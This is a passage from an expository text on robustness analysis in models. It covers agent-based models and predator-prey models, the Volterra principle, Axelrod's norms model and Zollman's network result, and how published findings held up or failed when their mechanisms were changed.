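- *Numerical identity* means that the two models produce exactly the same numbers. Nobody should expect this when chance plays a part.
- *Distributional equivalence* means that, over many runs, the two models produce distributions of results that statistical tests cannot tell apart.
- *Relational equivalence* means that the results of each model show the same internal relationships, for example that some quantity falls as the population grows.

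On the 20-by-20 grid, the first comparison failed the distributional standard but met the relational one. In both programs, the larger grid ended with fewer regions than the 10-by-10 grid. This decline had surprised Axelrod more than anything else about his own model.

Axtell and colleagues acknowledge that the distributional standard is easier to meet with fewer runs, because a small sample gives the test little power to detect a difference between the models. They suggest requiring evidence that the distributions differ by no more than a chosen margin.

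The relational standard usually makes more sense for testing a replaced mechanism, because a new rule nearly always shifts the numbers. Few modellers would abandon Schelling's result because a different moving rule gave 72 percent like neighbours instead of 80. The distributional standard is better suited to checking that two programs implement the same model, which is worth doing before changing anything.

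With the programs aligned, the team could change the mechanism and trust the comparison. When 100 agents were fixed in place, they had ended with about 20 cultures. When the agents could move in search of sugar, the average fell to 1.1. When the program paired agents at random, regardless of location, all ten runs ended with a single culture. So the lasting diversity in Axelrod's model was not robust to letting the agents move, because the copying rule needed a fixed set of neighbours to produce it.

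The exercise took Axelrod about 23 hours and Axtell about 37, not counting the writing. It also required a meeting, because the draft description of Axelrod's model left several points ambiguous.

### The Volterra principle

The best-known test of a result against changed mechanisms concerns predators and prey. During the First World War, fishing in the Adriatic declined, and fishery statistics showed that predatory fish had become more common relative to their prey. After the war the fleets returned and the ratio shifted back. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained the shift with a pair of equations, which Alfred Lotka also proposed:

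dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here V is the number of prey and P is the number of predators. The parameter r is the prey's growth rate when there are no predators, a measures how efficiently predators catch prey, b is the number of new predators per prey eaten, and m is the predators' death rate.

Both populations hold steady when both right-hand sides are zero. Dividing the first by V and the second by P gives

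V* = m/(ab)  and  P* = r/a

At equilibrium, the number of prey depends on how fast the predators die, and the number of predators depends on how fast the prey grow.

In this model the populations usually cycle around the equilibrium, but their averages equal the equilibrium values. Dividing the first equation by V shows that the per-capita growth rate of the prey is r − aP. Over a complete cycle the prey population returns to its starting value, so this rate averages zero and the average number of predators is r/a. The same argument applied to the second equation gives an average of m/(ab) for the prey.

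With r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and m = 0.5, the equilibrium is 10 prey and 10 predators. A poison that kills both species at an extra rate of 0.2 lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7. The equilibrium becomes 14 prey and 8 predators, so the prey become more numerous even though the poison kills them. This effect is called the Volterra principle, and it applies to anything that removes a constant share of both species. Fishing does this, which is why less fishing favoured the predatory fish. A farmer who sprays an insect pest and its predators with the same poison may end up with more of the pest.

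But the equations are very crude, because prey without predators would multiply forever and a predator's appetite has no limit. One replacement limits the prey population by changing rV to rV(1 − V/K), with a carrying capacity K of 100. The predators' equation doesn't change, so V* is still 10, but P* is now (r/a)(1 − V*/K), or 9. With the poison, the prey again rise to 14. Their growth rate per head before predation is 1 − 0.14 − 0.2 = 0.66, and dividing by a gives 6.6 predators.

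A second replacement limits how many prey each predator can eat. If handling each catch takes 0.1 units of time, the number of prey that one predator eats changes from aV to aV/(1 + 0.01V).

| Model | Before the poison | After the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Original equations | 10 prey, 10 predators | 14 prey, 8 predators |
| With a carrying capacity of 100 | 10 prey, 9 predators | 14 prey, 6.6 predators |
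| With the carrying capacity and handling time | 11.1 prey, 9.9 predators | 16.3 prey, 7.4 predators |

Each replacement raises the question of how to carry the original assumptions into the new equations. In the original equations, a poison that kills prey has the same effect as one that slows their breeding, because both lower r by 0.2. With a carrying capacity, the effects differ. A poison that slows breeding lowers r inside the term rV(1 − V/K), and the number of predators falls to 6.9, compared with 6.6 for a poison that kills prey. The principle holds in both cases, but a modeller should say which one was tested.

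Adding a carrying capacity for the prey does remove another well-known result. In the original equations, the population cycles continue forever at their initial size. With the carrying capacity, they die away and the populations settle at the equilibrium. Since the Volterra principle survives the same change, it makes little sense to ask whether the model as a whole is robust.

### Proving the principle for many rules at once

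Instead of trying one replacement after another, Räz proves the principle for a general pair of equations that leaves two of the rules open. With b kept in, they are

dV/dt = rV·f(V) − p(V)·P

dP/dt = b·p(V)·P − mP

The function f describes how crowding affects the growth of the prey. The function p is the feeding curve, the number of prey that each predator eats when there are V prey. Räz assumes that as V rises, f never rises and p always rises.

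At equilibrium, p(V*) = m/b, and the ratio of predators to prey is

P*/V* = b·r·f(V*)/m

A poison raises m. Each predator then has to eat more for the population to hold steady, so V* must rise. As it rises, f(V*) falls or stays the same. The poison also lowers r. Every change on the right-hand side therefore reduces the ratio or leaves it unchanged, and the ratio must fall. All three models in the table are special cases.

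The proof also shows that the principle could fail if prey do better in larger groups. In that case, f rises with V over some range, and the ratio can go up if f rises proportionally faster than p. Weisberg and Reisman had stated the principle for any system in which more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. Räz points out that this condition is too weak because it does not constrain f.

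It is less clear how much this exception matters, because a small dose of poison can reverse the principle only at an unstable equilibrium, which the populations move away from. Räz suggests that the principle can fail even at a stable equilibrium, but the article's own stability condition rules this out for small doses. An equilibrium is stable only if V·f(V)/p(V) falls as V rises, whereas the exception requires f(V)/p(V) to rise.

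Instability is a problem for the principle even when the proof applies. If predators get full and the prey have plenty of food, both populations can cycle permanently. Räz notes that Volterra's argument about averages doesn't cover these cycles, so a shift in the equilibrium may be a poor guide to average population sizes.

A general proof covers more rules than anyone could try by hand, but only rules that fit its equations. These equations assume that how much a predator eats depends on the number of prey, not on the number of competing predators. Some ecologists think such competition is essential, and Räz leaves open whether the principle holds when it is included. The proof also doesn't cover models that simulate individuals.

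### The simulated animals that died out

Weisberg and Reisman also tested the principle in agent-based models, which ecologists call individual-based models, where much of what happens to each animal depends on chance. One of the two model files that accompany their article adds a poison to the wolf-and-sheep simulation supplied with NetLogo.

Weisberg and Reisman's early attempts included a model in which one or both species died out at every parameter setting. This difference from the equations is to be expected, because a population in the equations can fall to a hundredth of a sheep and recover, while a simulated population dies out when its last sheep is eaten. According to NetLogo's description of its own model, the classic equations underestimate extinctions when populations are small. They concluded that they needed a model in which the two species could coexist. When they added a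 limit on the density of the prey, both species survived and the poison had the effect that Volterra predicted.

Houkes and Vaesen object that the expected result was now helping to select the model. When a new model failed to show the Volterra principle, Weisberg and Reisman kept the principle because it was already well documented. They faulted the model for not showing the principle, rather than for conflicting with the fact that real predators and prey coexist. On this view, reproducing the principle had become a design requirement for the new model, so a model that met it was not a test of the principle.

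Weisberg and Reisman said they replaced the model because one species always died out in it, so it could neither confirm nor contradict a claim about what poison does to two surviving populations. They required the new model to keep both species alive. This is a weaker requirement than the principle itself, because both species could have survived without responding to the poison as the principle predicts.

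This answers only part of the objection. Ecologists already knew from the equations with a carrying capacity that the density limit that rescued the model was compatible with the principle. The successful model was therefore less likely to contradict the principle than a fresh one would have been. The result should also be stated more narrowly, because the principle held in models where both species persist, and persistence was far from guaranteed. A modeller could choose the new model for coexistence alone, fix all its rules before adding the poison, and publish the discarded versions along with the successful one.

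Lisciandra separately objects that the move from equations to individuals changed many things besides replacing continuous populations with whole animals, including the density limit that Weisberg and Reisman had to add. Agreement between the two frameworks therefore can't show that any single assumption, such as continuous populations, was harmless.

### Feeding curves that look alike

Ecologists seldom know the exact form of a feeding curve, but they know its rough shape. A predator eats nothing when there are no prey and eats more as prey increase, until its intake levels off because it can't handle or digest any more. Several formulas fit this description, and *Structural sensitivity in the functional responses of predator-prey models* (2022) notes that ecologists have treated them as interchangeable. *Community response to enrichment is highly sensitive to model structure* (Fussmann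 and Blasius, 2005) tested whether they are interchangeable.

Fussmann and Blasius asked how much enrichment, meaning extra resources for the prey, makes a simple community unstable. The usual model represents enrichment as an increase in the carrying capacity K. Above a critical value of K, populations that were steady begin to swing widely. Fussmann and Blasius found that this critical value depended strongly on the choice of formula, even when the formulas' curves were almost indistinguishable.

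A calculation shows how large the effect can be. Take these three curves, where V is the density of prey:

- Holling: 3.05V/(1 + 2.68V)
- Ivlev: 1 − e^(−2V)
- Hyperbolic tangent: 0.99 tanh(1.48V)

Under the Holling, Ivlev and hyperbolic tangent curves, a well-fed predator eats about one unit of prey, and the curves never differ by more than 0.12 for prey densities up to 10. If the prey grow logistically with r = 1, the predators' death rate is 0.1, and each unit eaten becomes one unit of predator, the equilibrium loses its stability at a carrying capacity K of about 0.45 with the Holling curve, 1.07 with the Ivlev curve and 10.1 with the hyperbolic tangent. Data too noisy to distinguish the curves would leave the critical value of K uncertain by a factor of more than twenty.

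A parameter test would not have revealed this. Changing both parameters in the Holling formula by up to 20 percent moves the critical K only between 0.37 and 0.56, so an ecologist who had settled on that formula could truthfully report that the answer was insensitive to its parameters.

The reason is the shape of the curves at low prey densities. When prey become slightly more common, predators eat more in total, which pushes prey numbers back down. But the predators are also closer to being full, so the risk to each prey falls, which lets prey numbers keep rising. Which effect is stronger depends on how sharply the curve bends near the equilibrium, which here is at a prey density below 0.07. The hyperbolic tangent is almost straight there, while the Holling curve starts about twice as steeply and begins to bend immediately. The difference is easy to overlook on a graph of the whole range.

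Later work fits this explanation. The 2022 study of structural sensitivity joined pairs of curves where they crossed, using one formula at some prey densities and another at the rest. In the supplementary results, joining the curves did not consistently reduce sensitivity. In the Holling and Ivlev versions of the usual model, the behaviour matched that of whichever formula covered low and medium densities. An ecologist who wants to predict stability should therefore measure feeding when prey are scarce.

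The sensitivity also depends on assuming a constant environment. *No sensitivity to functional forms in the Rosenzweig-MacArthur model* (2022) added strong random fluctuations to the same kind of model and found similar behaviour under all three curves. With weaker fluctuations, all three still moved smoothly into large cycles as K increased, although the size of the cycles differed a little. Real environments fluctuate, so the differences between the formulas may matter less in a lake or a forest than in a model with a constant environment, depending on how strong the fluctuations are.

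Whether a result survives a change of mechanism also depends on what is compared. *Bifurcation analysis of the predator–prey model with the Allee effect* (2021) tested three similar formulas for the disadvantage predators face when they are few. All three produced the same possible kinds of behaviour, arranged in the same way relative to one another, but their predictions could differ considerably at any fixed set of parameters. The result is therefore robust as an account of what can happen, but not as a guide to managing a particular population.

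*Identifying the sources of structural sensitivity in partially specified biological models* (2020) presents a method for models with several uncertain curves. The method treats each curve as known only to within some error and calculates how much it contributes to the uncertainty about the model's behaviour, so that researchers can first measure the curve that contributes most.

### Taking a model apart until it breaks

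In *Robustness analysis: Deconstructing computational models for ecological theory and applications*, the ecologists Grimm and Berger (2016) argue that every model reflects the history of its design, since each early choice limits the later ones, and that this makes the findings of different models almost impossible to combine. Most modellers stop testing once they have shown that their model works. To address the problem, Grimm and Berger want them to continue, forcefully changing the model's parameters, structure and representation of processes until the mechanism no longer explains the observations. They compare this to detective work and do not think it can be reduced to a fixed set of techniques.

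The Volterra principle can be separated into parts in this way, starting with the poison, which acts on both species. In the original equations, a poison that kills only predators raises the prey from 10 to 14 and leaves the predators at 10, because their equilibrium depends on r and not on m. A poison that kills only prey leaves the prey at 10 and reduces the predators to 8. So when the poison kills both, the increase in prey comes entirely from the extra predator deaths, and the fall in predators from the extra prey deaths.

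The next test restores the full poison in the model with a carrying capacity of 100 and keeps raising the dose. The number of prey rises steadily to 25 at a dose of 0.75, when the last predators disappear, and then falls. Above a dose of 0.9 there are fewer prey than before spraying, and at a dose of 1 there are none. Raising the dose increases the number of prey only while predators remain, a condition that the original statement of the principle did not mention.

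Grimm and Berger hope to collect results of this kind, which show when a mechanism controls a system's behaviour and when it stops doing so. Grimm (2015) recommends starting from somebody else's model in *Replicating and breaking models*. Rebuilding an existing model takes less effort than inventing one, which leaves more time for trying to break it.

### Letting a program write the rules

All these tests cover only the alternatives the modeller thinks of. In a newer approach, which Epstein calls inverse generative social science, the modeller specifies a known pattern and a computer program searches for rules that could produce it.

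The search often uses genetic programming, a kind of genetic algorithm that works on rules instead of parameter sets. The modeller supplies building blocks, such as quantities an agent can observe and operations for combining them. The program assembles these into rules and scores each rule by how well the simulation's output matches the pattern.

Chathika Gunaratne and Ivan Garibay used this approach in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors* (2020), with a simulation of farming households in Long House Valley, Arizona, between about AD 800 and 1350. In the original model, a household whose farm failed moved to the nearest suitable plot. They had a program build alternative rules from factors the original had left out, and estimated statistically how much each factor contributed to the match with the archaeological record. The quality of the land and the presence of other households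 mattered more than closeness, and the simulation matched the record better when households moved further from their failed plots.

Such a search can supply many working alternatives that nobody would have written down, but it also automates the practice that Houkes and Vaesen objected to. The program keeps rules because they reproduce the pattern, so their agreement on that pattern doesn't test its robustness. The share of all the plausible rules tried that gave the pattern would be more informative, as would how closely the surviving rules agree on a result not used to score them. For example, a search for feeding curves that match ordinary feeding data could easily keep the Holling, Ivlev and hyperbolic tangent formulas, even though the point at which the populations become unstable would differ among them by a factor of twenty.

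## Published results that failed these tests

Robert Axelrod's *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986) used simulations to study how a group comes to obey a rule that no authority enforces. Only one of its two main results held up when other researchers ran the models for longer, changed the payoffs and replaced the reproduction rule.

### Punishing people who fail to punish

Axelrod's 20 agents get repeated chances to cheat. An agent that cheats gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. Each chance has a random probability, between 0 and 1, that any given agent will see the cheating. An agent cheats if its boldness is higher than this probability. Its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a cheat it has seen. The punished cheat loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

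After four rounds, agents who scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those who scored at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Small random mutations sometimes change a copy's boldness or vengefulness.

Axelrod ran this model five times, for 100 generations each. Two runs ended with bold agents who hardly ever punished, two with agents who were neither bold nor vengeful, and one with something like a working norm. He concluded that the norm would usually collapse, since the punisher loses points for a benefit that everybody shares. In a second model he added a metanorm, under which agents also punish anyone who sees cheating and doesn't punish it. As before, the punished agent loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. The norm held in all five runs, and Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent cheating if the starting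 conditions are favourable enough.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, reprogrammed both of Axelrod's models and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. In the basic model the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had concluded from much less evidence. In the metanorms model the norm was still in place after 100 generations in nearly every run, as he had reported, but it collapsed in most runs over the following hundreds of thousands of generations.

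When nobody cheats, there is nothing to punish, so an agent who would let a cheat go does as well as a vengeful one. Average vengefulness can then drift up or down by chance. If a bold mutant appears when vengefulness is low, the mutant cheats without being punished, outscores the others and spreads.

Recovering from widespread cheating is much harder. Suppose that 19 agents in the basic model always cheat and one agent punishes every cheater it sees. On average it sees half of them, so it loses 19 points a round by punishing them, while each cheater loses only 4.5 points from being punished.

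Mutation also makes the starting conditions irrelevant in the long run, because it can turn any population into any other. According to *Axelrod's metanorms models*, an online appendix on the mathematics, this would not be true if the mutation rate were zero. Axelrod's proviso about favourable starting conditions therefore applies only in the short run.

It is debatable how much a collapse after so many generations should count against Axelrod's result. If a generation stands for a week in which people imitate their more successful neighbours, 100 generations last about two years and a million last about 19,000. Few people who ask whether a norm will survive are thinking of 19,000 years. Galan and Izquierdo reply that the model doesn't fix the length of a generation, and that a claim about sustaining a norm, rather than delaying its collapse, is about the long run.

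Galan and Izquierdo's other changes don't depend on this argument. Axelrod's payoffs were extreme. An agent could gain at most 3 points a round from cheating, but could lose up to 171 points for being bold and up to 3,078 for failing to punish. When Galan and Izquierdo divided by ten both the points an agent lost by punishing a non-punisher and the points the non-punisher lost, the norm collapsed quickly and did not recover.

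A rough calculation shows why. Suppose all the other agents are fully vengeful, and let S be the probability of being seen. An agent that ignores a cheat saves 2 points but risks a 9-point penalty from each of 18 others, for an expected loss of 162S. Ignoring the cheat is therefore the better choice if S is below about 1 percent. If the penalty is 0.9 instead, the expected loss is 16.2S, and ignoring the cheat is better for any S up to about 12 percent.

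Raising the reward for cheating from 3 points to 10 had the opposite effect from what one would expect, because the norm then held in almost all runs. If everyone is vengeful, a cheat gains 3 points and loses 171S on average, while each of the others loses 1 point to the cheating and 2S to the cost of punishing. The cheat comes out ahead of the others when

4 − 169S > 0

which means when S is below 2.4 percent. With a reward of 10, the limit rises to 11/169, or 6.5 percent. Axelrod's agents can't set their boldness this finely, because it takes only eight values and the lowest one above zero is 1/7. At the original reward, an agent with a boldness of 1/7 falls behind the others by about 1.15 points a round. At the higher reward it falls behind by only 0.15, so slightly bold agents survive for longer. They keep cheating now and then, and this exposes the agents who don't punish.

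Galan and Izquierdo also replaced the reproduction rule with three others that express equally well the idea that successful agents leave more copies. In one, the program draws two agents at random, copies the one with the higher score, and does this 20 times. Under that rule the norm collapsed early and almost certainly for good. All three rules involve more chance than Axelrod's, so vengefulness drifts further when no agent is cheating.

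Axelrod's article also left open how agents reproduce when their scores are all equal, and this affected the results. When nobody cheats, all agents score zero and the standard deviation is zero, so every agent counts as one standard deviation above the average. Galan and Izquierdo let all 20 agents leave two copies and then deleted half of the copies at random. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod’s Model* (2010), thought this made little sense because the rule was meant to favour agents with better scores. They let tied agents leave one copy each. After a million generations, the norm had collapsed in 12.8 percent of their 1,000 runs, compared with nearly 70 percent of Galan and Izquierdo's.

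The treatment of ties may also explain a disagreement about mutation. Galan and Izquierdo found that the norm collapsed sooner when they cut the mutation rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, because rarer mutations left more time for chance to lower vengefulness before the next bold agent appeared. Mahmoud and colleagues found that collapse was most common at an intermediate rate. About 80 percent of their runs collapsed at a rate near 0.5 percent (with only ten runs at each rate), but none of their 50 runs at 0.01 percent, the lowest rate, collapsed within 400,000 generations. Under their treatment of ties, only mutation can change vengefulness while nobody cheats, so one would expect very rare mutations to slow the collapse, and longer runs might have collapsed as well.

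Axelrod's second result holds only in a narrower form. Punishing non-punishers can sustain a norm for a long time if the penalty is heavy and people break the norm often enough that its enforcers keep punishing. Galan and Izquierdo point out that the result also depends on using a single number to set both an agent's readiness to punish cheats and its readiness to punish non-punishers. If the two could vary separately, agents who obeyed the norm but avoided the burden of enforcing it would probably take over.

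### Scientists who hear less from each other

The philosopher Kevin Zollman's best-known result is that a scientific community can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's experiments. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) introduces it with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is in fact better than the old one. The researchers put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two think it worth trying. Each gets a mildly discouraging result, one that has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

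If all four researchers hear about both results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. None of them tries the treatment again, so they never discover the mistake. But if the most optimistic researcher had known only her own result, her probability would have stayed at about 0.56 and she would have kept trying the treatment.

In the simulations, the old treatment works half the time and the new one 50.1 percent of the time. In each round, every scientist gives 1,000 patients the treatment that seems better, then uses Bayes's rule to update on all the results for the new treatment that they can see. Zollman compared a cycle, in which each scientist sees the results of two neighbours, with a complete network, in which everyone sees all the results. A third network, the wheel, is a cycle with one member whom everybody can see. With ten scientists, the community settles on the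 better treatment in about 97 percent of runs on the cycle and about 89 percent on the complete network, but settling takes far longer on the cycle.

Zollman wrote in a footnote that the ranking of the three networks was the same for all parameter settings. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested this over a much wider range, varying the new treatment's success rate from 50.1 to 70 percent, community size from 4 to 100, and the number of patients per round from a few to several thousand, with at least 10,000 runs at each setting.

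With ten scientists treating 1,000 patients each, the cycle network's advantage over the complete network was under two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 percent of the time. No advantage could be detected when the treatment worked 52.5 percent of the time or more. The advantage also shrank when the scientists treated more patients per round and when the community was large. With 100 scientists and the original success rates, the complete network was right in 99.12 percent of runs and the cycle in all of them, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977.

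All these changes make misleading results rarer or less influential. If the new treatment works 50.1 percent of the time, a trial on 1,000 patients will still produce fewer than 500 successes about 46 percent of the time. At 51 percent this happens in about a quarter of trials, and at 52.5 percent in about one in twenty. A sparse network helps by limiting the spread of misleading results, so it is useful only where they are common.

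Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in Zollman's model, so his ranking may hold everywhere by margins too small to detect, though this hardly matters in practice. They also tested a later model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which scientists sometimes try the option they think worse. Sparse networks did better when scientists seldom did this, and complete networks did better when scientists did it often. Both effects faded as the better option became easier to recognise.

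Other researchers changed the rules. In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja (2018) started from Zollman's 2010 version, in which scientists have more flexible beliefs. They let the better theory become more successful and the worse one less successful as research goes on. Because the community always found the better theory given enough time, they measured how long it took. They also added criticism between rival camps and some caution. Their slides on the model describe one form of caution, in which scientists switch theories only after the rival has looked better for, for example, ten rounds.

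When the simulated scientists were cautious, the cycle no longer did better than the complete network, even when the problem was hard. Šešelja (2022) reports in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models* that criticism without caution did not close the gap. Zollman had already seen something similar when he gave his simulated scientists very strong initial opinions. The community needs somebody to keep testing the unpopular option for long enough, and a sparse network is only one way to arrange that.

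Borg, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry*, replaced the whole mechanism. They modeled a theory as a branching set of arguments, which scientists explore over simulated working days. Some arguments attack arguments of a rival theory, and unanswered attacks count against a theory. Well-connected communities did better in this model. According to Šešelja, one reason is that scientists working on one theory also learn about its rivals. Another is that poorly connected scientists know only parts of the debate and can easily miss important attacks.

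A model of problem-solving in organisations by Lazer and Friedman (2007), with quite different rules, does agree with Zollman's for complex tasks. Experiments with people have gone both ways. Mason and colleagues (2008) and Derex and Boyd (2016) found that less connected groups solved certain problems better, whereas Mason and Watts (2012) found an advantage for better-connected groups. (A recent review by Zollman lists Mason and Watts among the experiments in which limiting information sometimes helped, but Šešelja reports their finding correctly.)

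The claim that a community can be wrong because its members share too much now comes with conditions. Šešelja lists three: the problem is difficult, nothing else keeps a variety of views alive, and working on one theory gives no insight into its rivals. She adds that there may be more. Each condition comes from a test that the original result failed, and researchers can look for each one in a real field. The 2007 claim, that sparse networks do better "in many cases", didn't specify these conditions.

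Zollman now states the result in much the same way, writing in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) that the value of a diversity of approaches depends critically on how difficult the problem is, and citing Rosenstock and colleagues. The shape of a network also matters, along with the amount of sharing. *Ignorance in social networks* (2026) reports that ignorance persists to different degrees in networks of different shapes, even when their overall connectivity is the same.

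### Agents who had to help their own kind

Rosenstock and colleagues varied the parameters of Zollman's model and found values at which its result failed. The result of a cooperation model by Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod depended instead on an assumption expressed in a single symbol.

In *Evolution of Cooperation without Reciprocity* (2001), they asked whether individuals who never meet again, and know nothing of each other's past, could evolve to help each other. Each of their 100 agents has a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1 that others can see, and a tolerance. When agent A meets agent B, A helps if the distance between their tags is no greater than A's tolerance:

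|tag of A − tag of B| ≤ tolerance of A

Helping takes 0.1 points from the helper and gives the recipient 1 point. Every agent gets three chances per generation to help another randomly chosen agent. Each agent then compares its score with that of another random agent, and the one with the higher score leaves a copy in the next generation. Copies usually inherit both the tag and the tolerance, but one time in ten the tag changes to a random value, and one time in ten the tolerance changes slightly. Agents ended up helping in about 74 percent of meetings, and the authors concluded that a shared tag could sustain cooperation without memory or reputation.

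In the original tests, cooperation stayed common over a fair range of values for the number of meetings and the cost of helping. But tolerance can't fall below zero, and the distance between two identical tags is zero, so even an agent with the lowest possible tolerance has to help every agent with the same tag. Since most copies inherit their parent's tag, the population soon fills up with such agents.

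In a population where everyone has the same tag, an agent gives help three times and receives it three times on average, for a score of 3 − 0.3 = 2.7. An agent who kept the tag but refused to help would score 3, so it would leave more copies and its descendants would replace the helpers. The original rule makes this agent impossible, because an agent can only stop helping by having a different tag, and then the others are likely to stop helping it too.

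Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt tested this in *Does Similarity Breed Cooperation?* (2002). When they allowed agents to refuse help to others with the same tag, cooperation did not evolve. Bruce Edmonds and David Hales reached the same conclusion in *Replication, Replication and Replication* (2003) after programming the model twice, independently. They changed "no greater than" to "less than", so that an agent with zero tolerance helps nobody, and helping all but disappeared. (Their two programs had first agreed with each other but not with the published figures. They traced that difference to what happens when the two agents being compared have equal scores, the same sort of gap that caused trouble with Axelrod's norms.)

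No amount of sampling from the permitted range of tolerances could have revealed the problem, because the range excluded the agents who would have destroyed cooperation. The cooperation came from compulsory help for identical others, not, as the paper had presented it, from tolerance of similar others.

The model can still be useful if something in the target system prevents individuals from displaying the tag while withholding help. It is hard to see what would prevent this among people, since anyone can wear the badge or learn the accent. Some organisms come closer to meeting this condition. David Queller and colleagues (2003) studied a protein on the surface of cells in a species of slime mould that sticks to the same protein on other cells. Because a cell uses the protein both to recognise other carriers and to hold on to them, it can't easily do one without the other.

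### When the test itself was wrong

In *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (2006), the sociologists Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare tested Schelling's result by replacing his threshold with preferences that change gradually with the make-up of a neighbourhood. A Schelling agent who wants half its neighbours to be like itself is equally content with 50 percent and 100 percent, and equally discontented with 49 percent and none. Bruch and Mare reported that high segregation arose only with thresholds. They also analysed a survey in which people judged pictures of neighbourhoods with different racial mixes, and found that the judgements changed gradually with the mix.

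Together, these findings were a serious objection to Schelling's model as an account of real cities, because the model seemed to depend on a sharp threshold that real people didn't seem to have.

Three years later Arnout van de Rijt, David Siegel and Michael Macy published a comment in the same journal, having found an error in the simulation. With the error corrected, gradual preferences could also produce high segregation, so Schelling's result had not really failed the earlier robustness test.

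A small calculation shows that thresholds aren't necessary, and also why the answer depends on how much chance enters people's choices. Take two neighbourhoods of equal size and two groups of equal size. From time to time everybody chooses again between the neighbourhoods. With gradual preferences, the odds of choosing one over the other are e^(βd), where d is the difference between them in the share of one's own group, and β measures how much this counts compared with everything else. If the first group makes up a share x of the first neighbourhood, the pattern is steady when

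x = 1/(1 + e^(−β(2x − 1)))

An even mix always satisfies this equation, but when β is greater than 2, any small imbalance grows. At β = 3, the neighbourhoods end up divided about 93 to 7. At β = 1, they return to an even mix.

Suppose instead that people have a threshold, and care only whether their own group makes up at least half of the neighbourhood. After a slight chance imbalance, the neighbourhoods end up divided 73 to 27 at β = 1 and 95 to 5 at β = 3. A modeller who tried only β = 1 would conclude that segregation needs a threshold, while one who tried only β = 3 would conclude that the shape of the preference hardly matters. Someone choosing between a neighbourhood entirely of their own group and one entirely of the other picks their own 73 percent of the time with β = 1 and 95 percent of the time with β = 3.

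Bruch and Mare made a claim about what happens *only* with thresholds, so a single correct counterexample is enough to refute it. But anyone who rewrites a model can make the same kind of error. Researchers tend to check a program closely when its result is surprising, and a failed robustness test can escape this scrutiny because many people already suspect that simple models are fragile.

Bruch and Mare's rewritten program did produce segregation with thresholds, so running it with the old rule first would probably not have exposed the error. A better check would have been to make the gradual preference steeper until it was almost a threshold. The results should then have approached those of the threshold rule. Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy's comment is also a good reason to have somebody else repeat a failed test before discarding the original result.

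### Showing what is possible and giving advice

Whether a failure matters also depends on the model's purpose. Rosenstock and colleagues hold that a how-possibly explanation doesn't have to be robust. In their example, the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that words can't get their meanings by convention unless some linguistic convention already exists. Brian Skyrms answered with models in which simple learners arrive at shared signals without one. If the question is whether this can happen, one working model answers it, no matter how many other settings fail.

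The same is true of Zollman's four researchers. Their example proves, without a computer, that sharing results can lead a group to abandon the better treatment. What Rosenstock and colleagues found at other success rates doesn't affect this proof. But the program must still match its design.

In *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* (2018), Frey and Šešelja argue that calling models of science "how-possibly" explanations doesn't make them more informative, and that such models need robustness analysis before they have a clear use as evidence. Šešelja later argued that when a simplified model is new, we can say that its result is possible, but not under what conditions, or whether those conditions ever occur outside the program. She calls this an epistemically opaque how-possibly explanation. Testing can gradually turn it into a statement of what would happen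 in specified circumstances.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Showing that something is possible is worth publishing when somebody respectable has said it is impossible, as Quine had. Hardly anyone had claimed that communication could never harm science, so the likelihood of harm was more interesting than its mere possibility, and readers took Zollman's result to bear on real scientists. He had encouraged this reading by concluding in the 2007 paper that when accuracy matters above all, "we should prefer communities made up of more isolated individuals".

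The advice to isolate researchers has to work in communities whose parameter values nobody knows. A research director doesn't know how much better the better theory is, because finding that out is the purpose of the research. If the director wrongly assumes the problem is hard, isolating people gains nothing and slows everybody down. Even at Zollman's own success rates, a community of 100 would take about a hundred times as long to be right in 100 percent of cases as to be right in 99 percent.

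In another version of the abstract for *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock and coauthors say that only robust results should guide advice to real communities, and that reducing communication is "a robustly poor recommendation". The published article is milder. In it, they write that their confidence in the importance of the effect has decreased "to some degree", and they mention experiments that support the effect.

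They also point out that the advice is odd, because the benefit appears when communities are small, samples are small and the theories are hard to tell apart, which is when scientists most need all the data. If the danger is that people give up on a good theory after a few unlucky results, a community can demand more evidence before anyone abandons a theory, or encourage some members to be stubborn, while everyone keeps using all the data.

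## Why a result shared by several mechanisms is more likely to hold

Anyone who bases advice on robust results assumes that they are more likely than other results to hold in the world, and not just in more models. The simplest argument for this has four steps:

1. We don't know which mechanism operates in the target system, but we have several candidates.
2. The result follows, or is very likely, under each candidate.
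3. The true mechanism is one of the candidates, or resembles one of them in the respects that matter for the result.
4. So the result probably holds in the target system.

A result that appears under each of several mechanisms is mechanism-independent, but only across the mechanisms that people have tried. If the argument works, people can predict such a result without knowing how the system works.

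### Adding up the candidates

If exactly one of the mechanisms M_1, M_2 and so on operates, the probability of a result R is

P(R) = Σ P(M_i) × P(R | M_i)

where P(M_i) is the probability that M_i is the mechanism at work, and P(R | M_i) is the probability of R if it is.

Suppose that mechanisms A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Effect X has a probability of 0.9 under each of them. Effect Y has a probability of 0.9 under A, but only 0.1 under B or C. Then

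P(X) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.9

P(Y) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5

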